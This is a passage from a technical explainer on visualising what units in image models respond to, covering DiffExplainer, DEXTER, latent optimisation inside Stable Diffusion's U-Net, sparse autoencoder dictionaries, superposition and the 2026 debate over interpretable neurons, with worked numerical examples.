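DiffExplainer, by Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *DiffExplainer*, optimises only the text input. Its variable is a soft prompt, one or more vectors that take the place of words but need not match any real word. The gradient passes back through the classifier, the decoder, a fast diffusion model with fewer than ten steps, and the text encoder. Each optimisation step uses a new random starting latent z:

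t* = argmax E[ a(G(z, t)) ]

where t is the soft prompt and E is the average over z. With a fixed z, the prompt would fit that one latent and fail to produce other examples.

Pennisi and colleagues visualised class outputs of CaffeNet, and class outputs and last-layer features of a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. They could compare their results for the ResNet-50 features with Salient ImageNet, a dataset in which people labelled the main features of each class as core (responding to the object itself) or spurious (responding to something that often appears with it). In a study with 100 computer science students, DiffExplainer's pictures scored 3.08 out of 5 for resemblance to the highlighted parts of real photographs, compared with 2.40 for pictures from "feature attack", the optimisation method used for Salient ImageNet.

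They also labelled features automatically by checking whether the object appeared in the generated pictures. Agreement with the human labels exceeded 80 per cent for animal classes whose features were all core or all spurious, but was only about 50 per cent for classes with both kinds. These pictures had to activate the class as well as the feature, so they show less clearly what the feature responds to on its own. Some starting seeds also led to local optima that produced unclear pictures.

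*DEXTER* restricts the prompt to real words. It adjusts a single vector that influences how BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, completes a sentence such as "a picture of a … with … and …". The completed sentence is the prompt for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Choosing a word is normally an all-or-nothing decision with no useful gradient, so *DEXTER* uses a differentiable approximation called Gumbel-softmax. This allows the gradient to pass from the classifier through the diffusion model and BERT to the vector. That gradient proved too weak by itself, so a second objective also adjusts the vector to steer BERT towards the words that have worked best so far. BERT's weights stay fixed. Optimising a prompt takes about ten minutes per class.

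The next table shows how many of 100 pictures the same robust ResNet-50 assigned to the intended class, averaged over 30 classes.

| Source of the prompt | Classes with spurious features | Classes with core features |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | 43.1 | 86.4 |
| ChatGPT description | 41.2 | 78.5 |
| DiffExplainer caption | 33.2 | 47.7 |
| *DEXTER* | 63.0 | 87.9 |

The benefit is almost entirely in the classes with spurious features, where the class name doesn't mention the background that the network relies on. For core features, naming the class worked nearly as well. The DiffExplainer row uses captions in place of its soft prompts, so it is weak evidence about DiffExplainer's own pictures. The test also covered class outputs, not hidden features. For hidden features, *DEXTER* used prompts with a single optimised word, and such prompts averaged only 43.9 in the class test, compared with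 75.4 for longer ones.

### The argument for a learned prior

The argument for all these methods is that realistic images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and a good generator covers that part and little else. Searching within the generator's range should therefore avoid the noise while still finding what the unit responds to.

The claim about realistic images is hard to dispute, but it supports the method only for studying how a unit behaves on realistic images. Someone investigating adversarial examples needs the patterns that the generator excludes.

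The claim about coverage is weaker. A generator trained on ImageNet could draw ballrooms and jail cells, classes it had never trained on, for a network that classifies scenes. But DGN-AM drew faces badly, and Nguyen and colleagues got poor pictures of people and giraffes, which were not categories in their generator's training set. Stable Diffusion covers much more, but Augustin and colleagues report its usual trouble with hands and feet. When they tried to turn a photograph into one of a Clumber, a breed of spaniel, the model didn't associate the name with a dog and drew a person.

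Such failures are easy to notice when the intended subject is known. They are harder to notice with an unfamiliar hidden unit, because a search that can't reach the unit's preferred pattern still returns the best substitute. The toy unit 3x₁ − x₂ responds most strongly to a bright pixel beside a dark one. Among images of length 1, its maximum is about 3.16, but the generator, whose two pixels are always equal, can reach only about 1.41. The generator's best image is uniformly grey, which doesn't show that the unit responds to contrast.

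A generator may also be able to produce a pattern that no prompt will elicit. This happened with simple prompts for the four water neurons, and it is one reason to optimise the starting latent as well. A soft prompt is less restrictive than real words. In a study with 100 people, *DEXTER* conveyed concepts and context better, while DiffExplainer conveyed shape, texture and colour better. Many hidden units respond to textures and shapes that have no name, so restricting prompts to real words is a serious limitation for those units.

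Searching through a generator doesn't remove all the noise either. Some of the pictures Nguyen and colleagues optimised for an image-captioning network scored highly but were unrecognisable. Augustin and colleagues found it helpful to average the objective over 16 random crops with added noise, a precaution against adversarial changes much like the random transformations used in pixel space. Their starting latent alone has 16,384 numbers, enough for many small changes to add up.

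### Separating the unit from the generator's habits

A realistic picture can also contain things that don't raise the unit's activation. If a generator usually draws boats on water, a boat detector's picture will include water whether or not the water raises the activation. Nguyen and colleagues warn in their 2019 survey that a powerful prior makes such misleading pictures more likely.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the generator in DGN-AM makes everything look normal. They trained three networks, each on 1000 ordinary classes and 1000 altered ones. The altered images had their quarters shuffled for the first network, their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. Using the same generator for all three networks, they got cut-up, wrongly coloured or blurred pictures for the altered classes, while those for the ordinary classes often looked normal. This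 is good evidence that the generator doesn't impose normal structure and colour on everything. But the test covered only strong alterations to whole classes, in networks with the same architecture as the generator's encoder. It could easily miss a subtle addition to a hidden unit's picture.

*DEXTER* includes a test in which the search starts from misleading words, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The average score was almost unchanged, at 76.8 compared with 75.4, so the search can evidently recover from a bad first guess. The test doesn't rule out biases that Stable Diffusion introduces into every picture, since these remain the same whatever the starting word.

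The two influences can be hard to separate, as the class "bee" shows. For CaffeNet, DiffExplainer produced flowers without bees, whereas DGN-AM produced bees. Pennisi and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on flowers and that DGN-AM's generator hid this by reproducing its training data. Yet DGN-AM can also leave out the named object. When it was used to generate an image that a captioning network would describe as a bird on a branch, it produced branches with no bird. The captioning network gave the same caption to a real photograph with the bird edited out, which confirmed that the network was biased. The flowers might likewise reveal a bias in CaffeNet, or the soft prompt may have settled at a local optimum near "flower". Measuring the "bee" activation on real photographs with the bees removed would help to decide between these explanations.

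### Why this does not visualise the generator's own units

A DiG-IN search passes the gradient through Stable Diffusion's own units but maximises only the classifier's neuron. Maximising a U-Net channel instead would not be enough to visualise that channel. The classifier takes the finished picture as input, so the picture directly shows what activated the neuron. A U-Net channel, however, responds to a noisy latent at one time-step, under one prompt, before the picture exists. The program could search for a starting latent and prompt that activate the channel, but the finished picture would mix what activated it with the effects of the remaining layers and time-steps.

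The generator would also be both the object of study and the source of the image prior, so the same weights would determine what a channel responds to and which pictures look plausible. Nguyen and colleagues could tell these two influences apart by holding their generator fixed and changing the recognition network. To see what activates a channel inside the generator, the program has to optimise the latent that the U-Net receives at the chosen time-step, without having the model redraw it.

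## Optimising a unit inside a latent diffusion model, step by step

Szokalski and Modrzejewski's method, latent visualisation by optimisation (LVO), adjusts the latent that enters the U-Net until one channel or dictionary feature responds strongly at a chosen time-step. The program first needs the time-step and a starting image, and it decodes the latent into a picture only at the end.

The target layer is up1.1, in a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on UnlearnCanvas, a set of images showing 20 kinds of object in 50 artistic styles. The dictionary features come from the sparse autoencoder that Cywiński and Deja trained on this layer. Its dictionary has 20,480 features, 16 per channel. As a baseline, Szokalski and Modrzejewski ran the same procedure on single raw channels.

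### Choosing the time-steps

To find out when a feature matters, the program runs the model over its training set and records the 20 most active features for each image at each time-step. A feature's activity at a time-step is the share of images for which it is among those 20. If it is in the top 20 for 30 of 1000 images at t = 301, its activity at that time-step is 3 per cent.

LVO then keeps up to three of the highest peaks in activity, at least 100 time-steps apart. Suppose a feature has these peaks:

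| Time-step | 41 | 101 | 381 | 621 | 861 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity (%) | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The peak at 101 is excluded because it is only 60 steps from the higher peak at 41. The three highest remaining peaks are at 381, 41 and 621. Each gets its own optimisation, so the feature needs three visualisations instead of 1000.

The peaks reported for up1.1 all lie on the grid 1, 21, 41 and so on, which fits a sampler with 50 steps. Several lie at t = 1, the end of the grid. SciPy's `find_peaks`, which selects the peaks, ignores end points, so a reimplementation has to add a lower value at each end of the profile.

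A top-20 cut-off is much stricter for dictionary features than for channels, because it covers 0.1 per cent of the dictionary but 1.6 per cent of the channels. A feature that never makes the top 20 has no peaks, so LVO has no time-step at which to visualise it. Activity also measures how often a feature is among the strongest, not how strongly it can respond. For one dictionary feature, the optimisation reached the highest activation at the least active of the feature's three peaks.

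### Steering the model to make a starting image

The diffusion model next generates a picture while the program pushes up1.1 in the feature's direction:

h ← h + λd, where λ = γ · max f(x)

Here d is the feature's decoder direction, the vector that the autoencoder contributes to the layer when the feature is active. The activation f(x) is measured at the current time-step, and the maximum is taken over the autoencoder's training set. The user sets the steering strength γ. For a raw channel, d is the channel's own direction.

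Suppose the largest recorded activation at t = 301 is 2. With γ = 500, λ is 500 × 2 = 1000. Cywiński and Deja scaled every decoder direction to length 1, so the program adds a vector of length 1000 at every position. At a time-step where the largest activation is only 0.2, the vector has length 100. The program therefore adds the longest vectors at the time-steps where the feature's largest recorded activation is highest.

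The formula adapts one that Cywiński and Deja used to check that their style features produce those styles. They steered with an empty prompt and multiplied by the feature's average activation on images of the concept, whereas LVO uses the maximum. LVO also steers only at time-steps where the feature's activity is above zero. This gave slightly less washed-out pictures than steering at every time-step, and for channel 19 it gave a recognisable bird.

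Szokalski and Modrzejewski tried strengths from 1 to 1000. For raw channels, values below 50 produced no meaningful differences. At a strength of 10, channel 5 produced something like a house, but unrelated channels produced the same shape with the same random seed, so the shape came from the seed. Strengths of 50 and 100 produced structures resembling leaves, textures and crowds, while 1000 produced noise or flat colour. They chose 50 because it was strong enough to suggest an object but weak enough that the optimisation could still change it.

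Most dictionary features showed no effect until the strength reached 500 or 1000, and 500 became the standard setting. Szokalski and Modrzejewski attribute the tenfold difference to the sparsity of dictionary activations. A decoder direction and a single channel both have length 1, so length can't explain the difference.

The encoder turns the steered picture into a latent once, before the optimisation starts. Each feature gets five starting images, from five fixed seeds.

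### Why the start matters

The comparison covered six raw channels and six dictionary features, each optimised once from random noise and once from a steered image. Every run that started from random noise ended as noise, with the raw channels giving dense fragments that had no recognisable structure. From steered images, channel 19 showed trees and hills, channel 25 feathers and bird-like shapes, and channel 30 flowers. Dictionary feature 15 gave diagonal green strokes and feature 21 leaf-like shapes.

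Szokalski and Modrzejewski's explanation is that a deep unit has many local maxima, and the ascent is more likely to end at an interpretable one if it starts where images already look plausible. Unlike the generator methods, a steered start places no hard limit on where the search can go. For at least one dictionary feature, the finished picture showed a clear structure that the steered pictures lacked, so the optimisation does more than copy its starting point.

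The comparison probably overstates the need for a steered start. The six channels and six features were the ones whose steered images had looked most promising. The test also came early in the tuning, before Szokalski and Modrzejewski had settled on spectral filtering, random transformations or any of the penalties. A start from noise might do better with the final settings, but they don't report testing this.

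*SALVE* (2025) describes optimising images for dictionary features from a noise start in a recognition network, using a total variation penalty, a penalty on large pixel values and random transformations. The need for a steered start may therefore have more to do with this layer of the diffusion model than with dictionary features in general.

The autoencoder may contribute to the failure. At each position, Cywiński and Deja's autoencoder keeps the 32 largest feature activations and sets the others to zero. If a feature is outside the top 32 at every position, its activation and gradient are both zero, so gradient ascent cannot increase it and a latent that began as noise would stay noise. Starting from a steered image makes it more likely that the feature is already active. Maximising the encoder's score before the cut to 32 can also avoid the problem. The raw channels must have failed for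 another reason, because they have no such cut-off.

### Optimising the latent instead of the pixels

Optimising the latent directly is roughly ten times faster because the image encoder doesn't have to run at each step. The gradient is also cleaner, because the encoder halves the grid three times and each halving can add a checkerboard pattern.

The latent also has 48 times fewer values to adjust than the pixel image, so there are fewer places for faint changes to add up. But each position in the latent represents a block of 8 × 8 pixels, and the decoder fills in the texture within it. Some of the fine detail in an LVO picture therefore reflects the textures the decoder usually produces rather than what the unit responds to.

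Stable Diffusion multiplies its encoder's output by a scale factor, given as 0.18215 in the model configuration in Hugging Face's *v1 inference*. This reduces the standard deviation of the latents from about 5.5 to about 1. The program optimises the rescaled latent and divides it by 0.18215 before decoding.

### Matching the noise to the time-step

Because the U-Net expects a particular proportion of noise at each time-step, Szokalski and Modrzejewski argue that a clean latent would give a picture belonging to a much later stage of denoising. LVO therefore keeps a clean latent z but gives the U-Net a noisy version of it:

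z_noise = √ᾱₜ · z + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

This is the mixing formula from diffusion training, with the optimised latent in place of a training image. The program draws new Gaussian noise ε at every step.

The weights depend on the noise schedule. CompVis' *stable diffusion v1 1*, the model card of an earlier release in the same series, gives β values from 0.00085 to 0.012 over 1000 time-steps on a "scaled linear" schedule. In such a schedule, the square root of β rises linearly:

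√βₜ = √0.00085 + (t / 999)(√0.012 − √0.00085)

Here t runs from 0 to 999, as is usual in software, so the product that gives ᾱₜ starts at step 0. The last column of the table shows how one latent value, z = 2, changes when the noise draw is ε = −1.

| Time-step | Signal weight √ᾱₜ | Noise weight √(1 − ᾱₜ) | Value entering the U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.041 | 1.96 |
| 301 | 0.767 | 0.641 | 0.89 |
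| 621 | 0.376 | 0.927 | −0.17 |

The noise hardly matters at t = 1 but dominates at t = 621, where the same latent value would enter the U-Net as 1.68 if ε were 1 instead of −1. The linear schedule of Ho and colleagues would leave even less signal at t = 621, with a weight of about 0.14. Stable Diffusion's schedule never removes the signal completely (its weight is still about 0.07 at t = 999), so LVO can in principle optimise at any time-step.

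Fresh noise also affects which patterns can grow. A pattern that raises the activation only in combination with one particular noise draw loses its advantage at the next step. Over many steps, the program approximates

z* = argmax E[ a(√ᾱₜ · z + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε) ]

where E is the average over noise draws. This resembles the averaging over random shifts and rotations, but the noise weight comes from the schedule, so the user doesn't have to choose it.

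The signal weight also scales the gradient. At t = 621, a small change in z changes the U-Net's input by only 0.376 times as much, so the activation's gradient with respect to z is scaled by the same factor. The penalties apply to the clean latent, so their gradients aren't scaled this way. With fixed weights, the penalties therefore tend to have more influence at noisier time-steps.

The noise improved some pictures and degraded others, so Szokalski and Modrzejewski made it optional. They ran each comparison with and without it and reported the better result for each feature.

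### Keeping the latent within the decoder's range

The decoder learned to produce images from latents with a standard deviation of about 1. If their values followed a standard normal distribution, 99.7 per cent of the 16,384 values would lie between −3 and 3, and only about 44 would fall outside. Gradient ascent can push values far beyond this range, which causes oversaturation, so LVO adds two penalties to prevent it.

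The range penalty applies only to values beyond 3 in either direction:

R_range(z) = mean( max(|z| − 3, 0)² )

Before averaging, a value of 2.9 adds nothing to the penalty, 3.1 adds 0.01 and 5 adds 4. Values just outside the limit should add little, because real latents contain a few of them.

The moment penalty compares the latent's mean and standard deviation with those of a standard normal distribution:

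R_moment(z) = |mean(z)| + |std(z) − 1|

Four small latents show how the penalties differ. The standard deviation here divides by the number of values.

| Latent | Mean | Standard deviation | Range penalty | Moment penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| (5, −1, 5, −1) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4, −4 and thirty zeros | 0 | 1 | 0.06 | 0 |

In the third row, the two 5s exceed the limit by 2, so the range penalty is (4 + 0 + 4 + 0) / 4 = 2. The moment penalty is 4, with 2 from the mean and 2 from the standard deviation. With a weight of 0.5 each, the two penalties subtract 3 from the objective. The uniform latent in the second row stays within the range, so only the moment penalty applies. The latent in the last row has two extreme values, but its mean and standard deviation match their targets, so it incurs only the range penalty.

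The moment penalty also helps keep the U-Net's input at the scale it had in training. When z has a standard deviation of 1, so does the noisy mixture at every time-step. If z's standard deviation is 3, the mixture's is about 2.4 at t = 301, even with the right proportion of noise.

The penalties rely on an approximation, because rescaling sets the overall spread of the latents but not the shape of their distribution. The moment penalty also averages over the whole latent, so a high mean in one of the four channels can cancel a low mean in another, even though the decoder treats the channels differently.

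For raw channels, a light range penalty mostly improved the colour balance, while heavier ones turned the colours grey. The moment penalty had inconsistent effects on raw channels but improved four of the six dictionary features.

### The complete loop

For each peak and each starting image, the program repeats these operations 100 times:

1. Apply a small random shift, rotation and change of scale to the latent z.
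2. If the noise switch is on, mix in fresh noise for time-step t.
3. Run the U-Net as far as up1.1 and compute the activation a of the channel or dictionary feature.
4. Subtract the weighted penalties from a.
5. Backpropagate to z, then filter the gradient's spectrum and, for raw channels, blur the gradient.
6. Update z with Adam.

The random transformation should come before the noise is added. Rotating and rescaling a grid averages neighbouring values, and averaging independent noise values makes the noise weaker and smoother than the noise in the U-Net's training inputs. After the last update, the decoder turns z into the picture.

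Adam is a variant of gradient ascent that divides the gradient for each latent value by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. Each value therefore moves by up to roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of its gradient. Values whose gradient keeps changing sign between noise draws move less.

The final settings were as follows.

| Setting | Raw channel | SAE feature |
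|---|---|---|
| Steering strength γ | 50 | 500 |
| Time-steps for steering | active ones only | active ones only |
| Schedule-matched noise | on or off, by feature | on or off, by feature |
| Spectral filtering | on | on |
| Adam learning rate | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Optimisation steps | 100 | 100 |
| Shift / rotation / scale | 1 position / 5° / 1.1 | 1 position / 5° / 1.1 |
| Total variation weight | 0.5 | 0 |
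| Range penalty weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Moment penalty weight | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gradient blur | 0.5 | 0 |

Szokalski and Modrzejewski tuned one group of settings at a time and changed the baseline only when the pictures looked better. This takes fewer trials than testing combinations, but it can miss settings that work well only together. For example, they set the weight of the total variation penalty to zero for dictionary features before tuning the range and moment penalties.

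Their description omits two details that anyone who wants to reproduce the pictures exactly would have to take from the published code. One is how the activations at the layer's 256 positions are combined into the single number a. Averaging them favours patterns that repeat across the picture, while using the value at one position favours a single copy of the pattern.

The other is the prompt used during optimisation, which also affects the activation. An empty prompt is the natural choice, because whatever activates the feature must then be in the latent. Cywiński and Deja trained their autoencoder only on activations from the half of the computation that uses the prompt, so an empty prompt takes it outside its training data. Their results suggest that this isn't a serious problem, because a simple classifier could identify the object in a picture from the features' activations in the half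 that doesn't use the prompt.

### Stopping before the artefacts return

Szokalski and Modrzejewski tested learning rates of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for 100, 200, 1000 and 2000 steps, on two raw channels and two dictionary features. At a learning rate of 0.001, the optimisation had not converged after 100 or 200 steps. At 0.05 and 0.1, it had converged after 100 steps, and running it for 1000 steps or more only added artefacts.

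Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps gives a rough limit on how far Adam can move each latent value, and this limit accounts for most of the pattern:

| Learning rate | 100 steps | 1000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 |

A limit of 0.1 is small compared with the latent's standard deviation of 1, so the image can barely change from its starting point. Channel 19 gave coherent images at limits of 5 and 10, including in a run of 1000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. The artefacts appeared at limits of 50 and above. The final settings use a limit of 5, which is large enough for the gradient to replace the starting image completely.

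Adam itself may help bring the noise back. With spectral filtering, coarse shapes form first. Once they settle, their part of the gradient shrinks and mostly fine patterns remain. Adam then divides by this smaller gradient, so the fine patterns cause larger steps. Stopping after 100 steps therefore acts as another regulariser, and when to stop depends on what looks good to a person.

### Computing cost

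One run of 100 Adam steps takes about a minute on one A100 data-centre GPU. Recording activations over the whole training set to find the active time-steps took the most compute and needed several GPUs. The complete study, including all the tuning, took about 12 hours on eight A100s, or 96 GPU-hours. That excludes training the autoencoder, which took Cywiński and Deja almost 28 hours on one smaller GPU.

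Fully examining one feature, with three peaks, five starting images and both noise settings, takes 30 runs, or half an hour at one minute each. At that rate, the whole dictionary would take about 10,000 GPU-hours, and even one picture per feature would take about 340. LVO is therefore better suited to examining a few chosen features than to surveying a layer.

### A check on early layers

Szokalski and Modrzejewski got clear pictures from raw channels in early convolutional layers, without a sparse autoencoder or the full set of regularisers. Across five seeds, the patterns were much like those known from GoogLeNet's early layers.

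The early layers' success is good evidence that optimising a latent through a U-Net can work in a diffusion model. Szokalski and Modrzejewski attribute the difference from up1.1 to the gradient's shorter path, which adds less noise.

Early units are also simpler. They respond to small areas and behave more like linear detectors, so gradient ascent has few poor local maxima to get stuck in. The check doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, which call for different remedies. Better regularisers can clean up a noisy gradient, but if a deep channel responds to several unrelated things, it is better to optimise a different unit.

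## Channels, neurons and learned dictionary features

Gradient ascent shows what a unit responds to, so a unit that responds to two unrelated things can give a confusing picture even with good regularisers. Many researchers have blamed such mixtures for making neural networks hard to interpret, and study features learned by sparse autoencoders instead of the network's own units. In the autumn of 2026, several researchers argued that individual neurons are much easier to interpret than most of the field had assumed. Whether their results apply to Stable Diffusion depends partly on what counts as a neuron.

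### Channels and neurons

A raw channel's activation is simply one coordinate, hᵢ, of a layer's output h. A neuron in the strict sense has more structure. In a transformer, the neurons are the hidden units of the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. This part of each block expands the vector at each position into a wider hidden layer and then projects it back down. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, define a neuron as one of these hidden units, with a single activation computed after the nonlinearity. In a simple MLP with input x, the activation of neuron j is

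nⱼ = σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

where σ is the nonlinearity. The neuron then adds nⱼuⱼ to the MLP's output. The weights wⱼ determine what the neuron responds to, and the fixed vector uⱼ determines what it contributes. Many recent models multiply the result by a second weighted sum, so activations can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Researchers then often interpret the two signs, or poles, separately.

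The nonlinearity σ makes the individual coordinates matter. For example, the ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). But if only linear operations follow a layer, the next weights can undo any rotation exactly, so no single coordinate has a special role.

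The layer up1.1 is an attention block. Its 1280 output channels are the sum of the block's input and a linear projection, with no nonlinearity at the end, so they aren't neurons. The next block normalises them and applies a nonlinearity to each, which may make them more meaningful than arbitrary directions, but it also passes them on through a linear shortcut. The neurons of up1.1 are the 5120 hidden units of its MLP. Szokalski and Modrzejewski compared dictionary features with the output channels, not these neurons.

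### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from a large set of recorded activation vectors, while the network that produced them stays unchanged. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the standard equations, which they used on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. For an activation vector h, they are

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

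ĥ = c + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

The encoder weights eᵢ and the bias bᵢ determine the activation fᵢ of feature i. The decoder then rebuilds h as ĥ by adding up the decoder directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its feature's activation, and a constant vector c. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activation, which pushes most features to zero. It includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing ĥ, for example by making every fᵢ ten times smaller and every dᵢ ten times longer.

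This penalty also makes the reconstruction too weak. Suppose h is a single decoder direction of length 1, and its feature reconstructs it with strength s. The loss is then (1 − s)² + λs, which is lowest at s = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest at s = 0.9, but an exact reconstruction needs s = 1.

A top-k autoencoder avoids this by keeping the k largest encoder scores and setting the others to zero. This fixes the number of active features, so the autoencoder can train on the reconstruction error without a penalty on activation. A drawback is that it uses the same k for simple and complex images, such as a blank wall and a crowded street.

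Cywiński and Deja's SAeUron dictionary is of this type, with k = 32, so at most 0.16 per cent of its 20,480 features are active at any position. An image generated in 50 steps supplies 50 × 256 = 12,800 training vectors, and the same dictionary is used for all time-steps. The encoder and decoder each have about 26 million weights. The training activations came from the model fine-tuned on UnlearnCanvas, so concepts outside that dataset may have no feature of their own.

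LVO maximises the encoder's score, whereas steering adds the decoder direction to the layer, and the encoder and decoder directions can differ. For example, a layer might have two channels and two features, with decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product h · d₁ is 1 when only feature 1 is present, but it is still 0.6 when only feature 2 is present. The encoder weights e₁ = (1, −0.75) subtract this overlap, giving 1 for feature 1 and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for feature 2. Adding feature 2 to an image during optimisation would therefore raise h · d₁ but not e₁ · h.

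| Unit | What determines its activation | What it adds to the layer | Number in up1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output channel | One coordinate of h | The same coordinate | 1280 |
| MLP neuron | Incoming weights and a nonlinearity | Its outgoing vector | 5120 |
| Dictionary feature | Encoder weights and the top-32 cut | Its decoder direction | 20,480 |

### Five features in two channels

A layer can have more features than channels if the features' directions overlap. Suppose a layer with two channels has five features, A to E, whose directions have length 1 and are evenly spaced around a circle. The last column shows the activation of an encoder for A, with weights (0.81, 0.59) and a bias of −0.31.

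| Feature present | Angle | Direction | Horizontal channel | Encoder for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36° | (0.81, 0.59) | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| B | 108° | (−0.31, 0.95) | −0.31 | 0 |
| C | 180° | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| D | 252° | (−0.31, −0.95) | −0.31 | 0 |
| E | 324° | (0.81, −0.59) | 0.81 | 0 |

The horizontal channel responds equally to A and E. The encoder responds only to A, because its bias cancels the score of 0.31 that its weights give B and E. The bias also lowers the encoder's response to A from 1 to 0.69. A top-k autoencoder with k = 1 would need no bias here and would give the correct value for A.

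Suppose an image can contain each feature at a strength of up to 1. An image with both A and E at full strength raises the horizontal channel to 1.62, twice the value for either alone, so gradient ascent tends to produce a mixture. In the encoder's score, A counts for 1 and its neighbours B and E for only 0.31 each. The image that maximises the encoder's activation is therefore mostly A, but adding B and E raises the activation from 0.69 to 1.31. Dictionary features can reduce mixing, but they don't eliminate it.

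The dictionary fails if A and C occur together. Their sum is (−0.19, 0.59), which points in B's direction. If every feature has the same kind of encoder, B becomes active and the other four stay at zero. The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the same confusion in a two-neuron example, where "dog" and "heart" together can look like "apple". Packing in extra features therefore works well only if few features are active at once.

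Researchers call this arrangement superposition. The overlaps can be much smaller in a real layer. Two random directions in 1280 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.03, compared with 0.31 for neighbours in the example. If 31 other features are active at equal strength in random directions, their combined interference with a feature's score is typically about 0.16, while the feature itself contributes 1.

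### Polysemantic and multifaceted units

According to AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, a single feature determines whether a monosemantic neuron activates strongly, while any of several features can activate a polysemantic one. The horizontal channel in the example is polysemantic if A and E are unrelated concepts.

A multifaceted unit also responds to images that look different, but they are all instances of one concept. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune gave the example of a class unit for "grocery store", which has to respond to both rows of produce and storefronts. Ordinary activation maximisation tends to mix the two. The researchers therefore grouped the training images that activated a unit, averaged some images from each group, and started the optimisation from each average, which produced a separate picture for each facet.

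Optimising from several starting images is enough to explain a multifaceted unit, because the unit represents only one concept. It can also separate the subjects of a polysemantic unit, but that unit remains a poor basis for an explanation because its activation doesn't indicate which subject is present. A learned dictionary can address this, though it may also split a concept that the network treats as one. With enough features, for example, it could have one for storefronts and another for produce.

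Feature visualisations can't always show whether a neuron detects one feature or several. The best-known supposed polysemantic neuron is in GoogLeNet, which many papers call InceptionV1. Its visualisations contain cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info gives the older interpretation, that cats and cars share no underlying feature and the neuron learned to detect both. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who helped to discover many of GoogLeNet's features, now thinks that the neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The cats and cars would then be facets of a single feature. Both interpretations fit the visualisations, but one could test them by showing the network V shapes in images without cats or cars, and cats and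 cars with the V shape removed.

### The argument for dictionaries

The usual argument for dictionaries is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so neurons must mix concepts, and researchers need a dictionary to separate them.

Templeton and colleagues base the premise on two hypotheses: that networks represent concepts as directions, and that they fit in extra concepts by using directions that are almost at right angles. The five-feature example shows that this packing is possible. Researchers at Anthropic also trained a small network with 30 neurons to store 400 features, and it used superposition. This doesn't establish that a large network trained on natural images or text does the same.

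The evidence for mixing came from looking at neurons. Anthropic (2023) concluded in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. In the small language model studied there, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still describes polysemanticity as widespread in language models. For vision, *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) shows a neuron in the last layer of DINOv2, a recognition network, that is most strongly activated by images including dogs, violins and oceans.

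There is also substantial evidence that dictionaries help. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token (a short piece of text), and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the dictionary was trained only on text. However, the dictionaries were far from complete. They missed up to 35 per cent of the variance, and 65 per cent of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

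A neuron can respond to several features without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other explanations. The network may have no more features than neurons, but represent them in directions that don't line up with individual neurons. For example, if two features have directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), the second channel responds equally to both, but a rotation separates them perfectly without a larger dictionary. The network may also represent some features nonlinearly, or combine simpler elements without a separate feature for each combination. A dictionary of linear directions may describe the last two cases badly.

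If a neuron mixes concepts, they can be separated without an SAE. DUNE splits a neuron according to which units in the previous layer activated it. Suppose a neuron has weights (2, 3) on two such units. Dogs activate the units as (1, 0) and violins as (0, 1), so the contributions to the neuron are (2, 0) for dogs and (0, 3) for violins. DUNE groups the contributions from the images that activate the neuron most strongly and creates one subunit for each group, here with weights (2, 0) and (0, 3). It divides weights that matter to no particular group equally among the subunits. The subunits' activations always add up to the neuron's original value before the nonlinearity, so the network's behaviour doesn't change. An SAE can't guarantee this, because its reconstruction is only approximate.

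Bağcı and colleagues report that the subunits were at least as monosemantic as those from the best existing methods. The method assumes that different concepts reach the neuron through different units, and it can find only concepts that appear among the neuron's strongest images. One advantage is that a researcher could visualise each subunit directly.

### The 2026 case for neurons

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that researchers misread the original evidence from GoogLeNet. The main example of superposition was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata, who helped find this circuit, now reports that no later neuron uses that combination of neurons.

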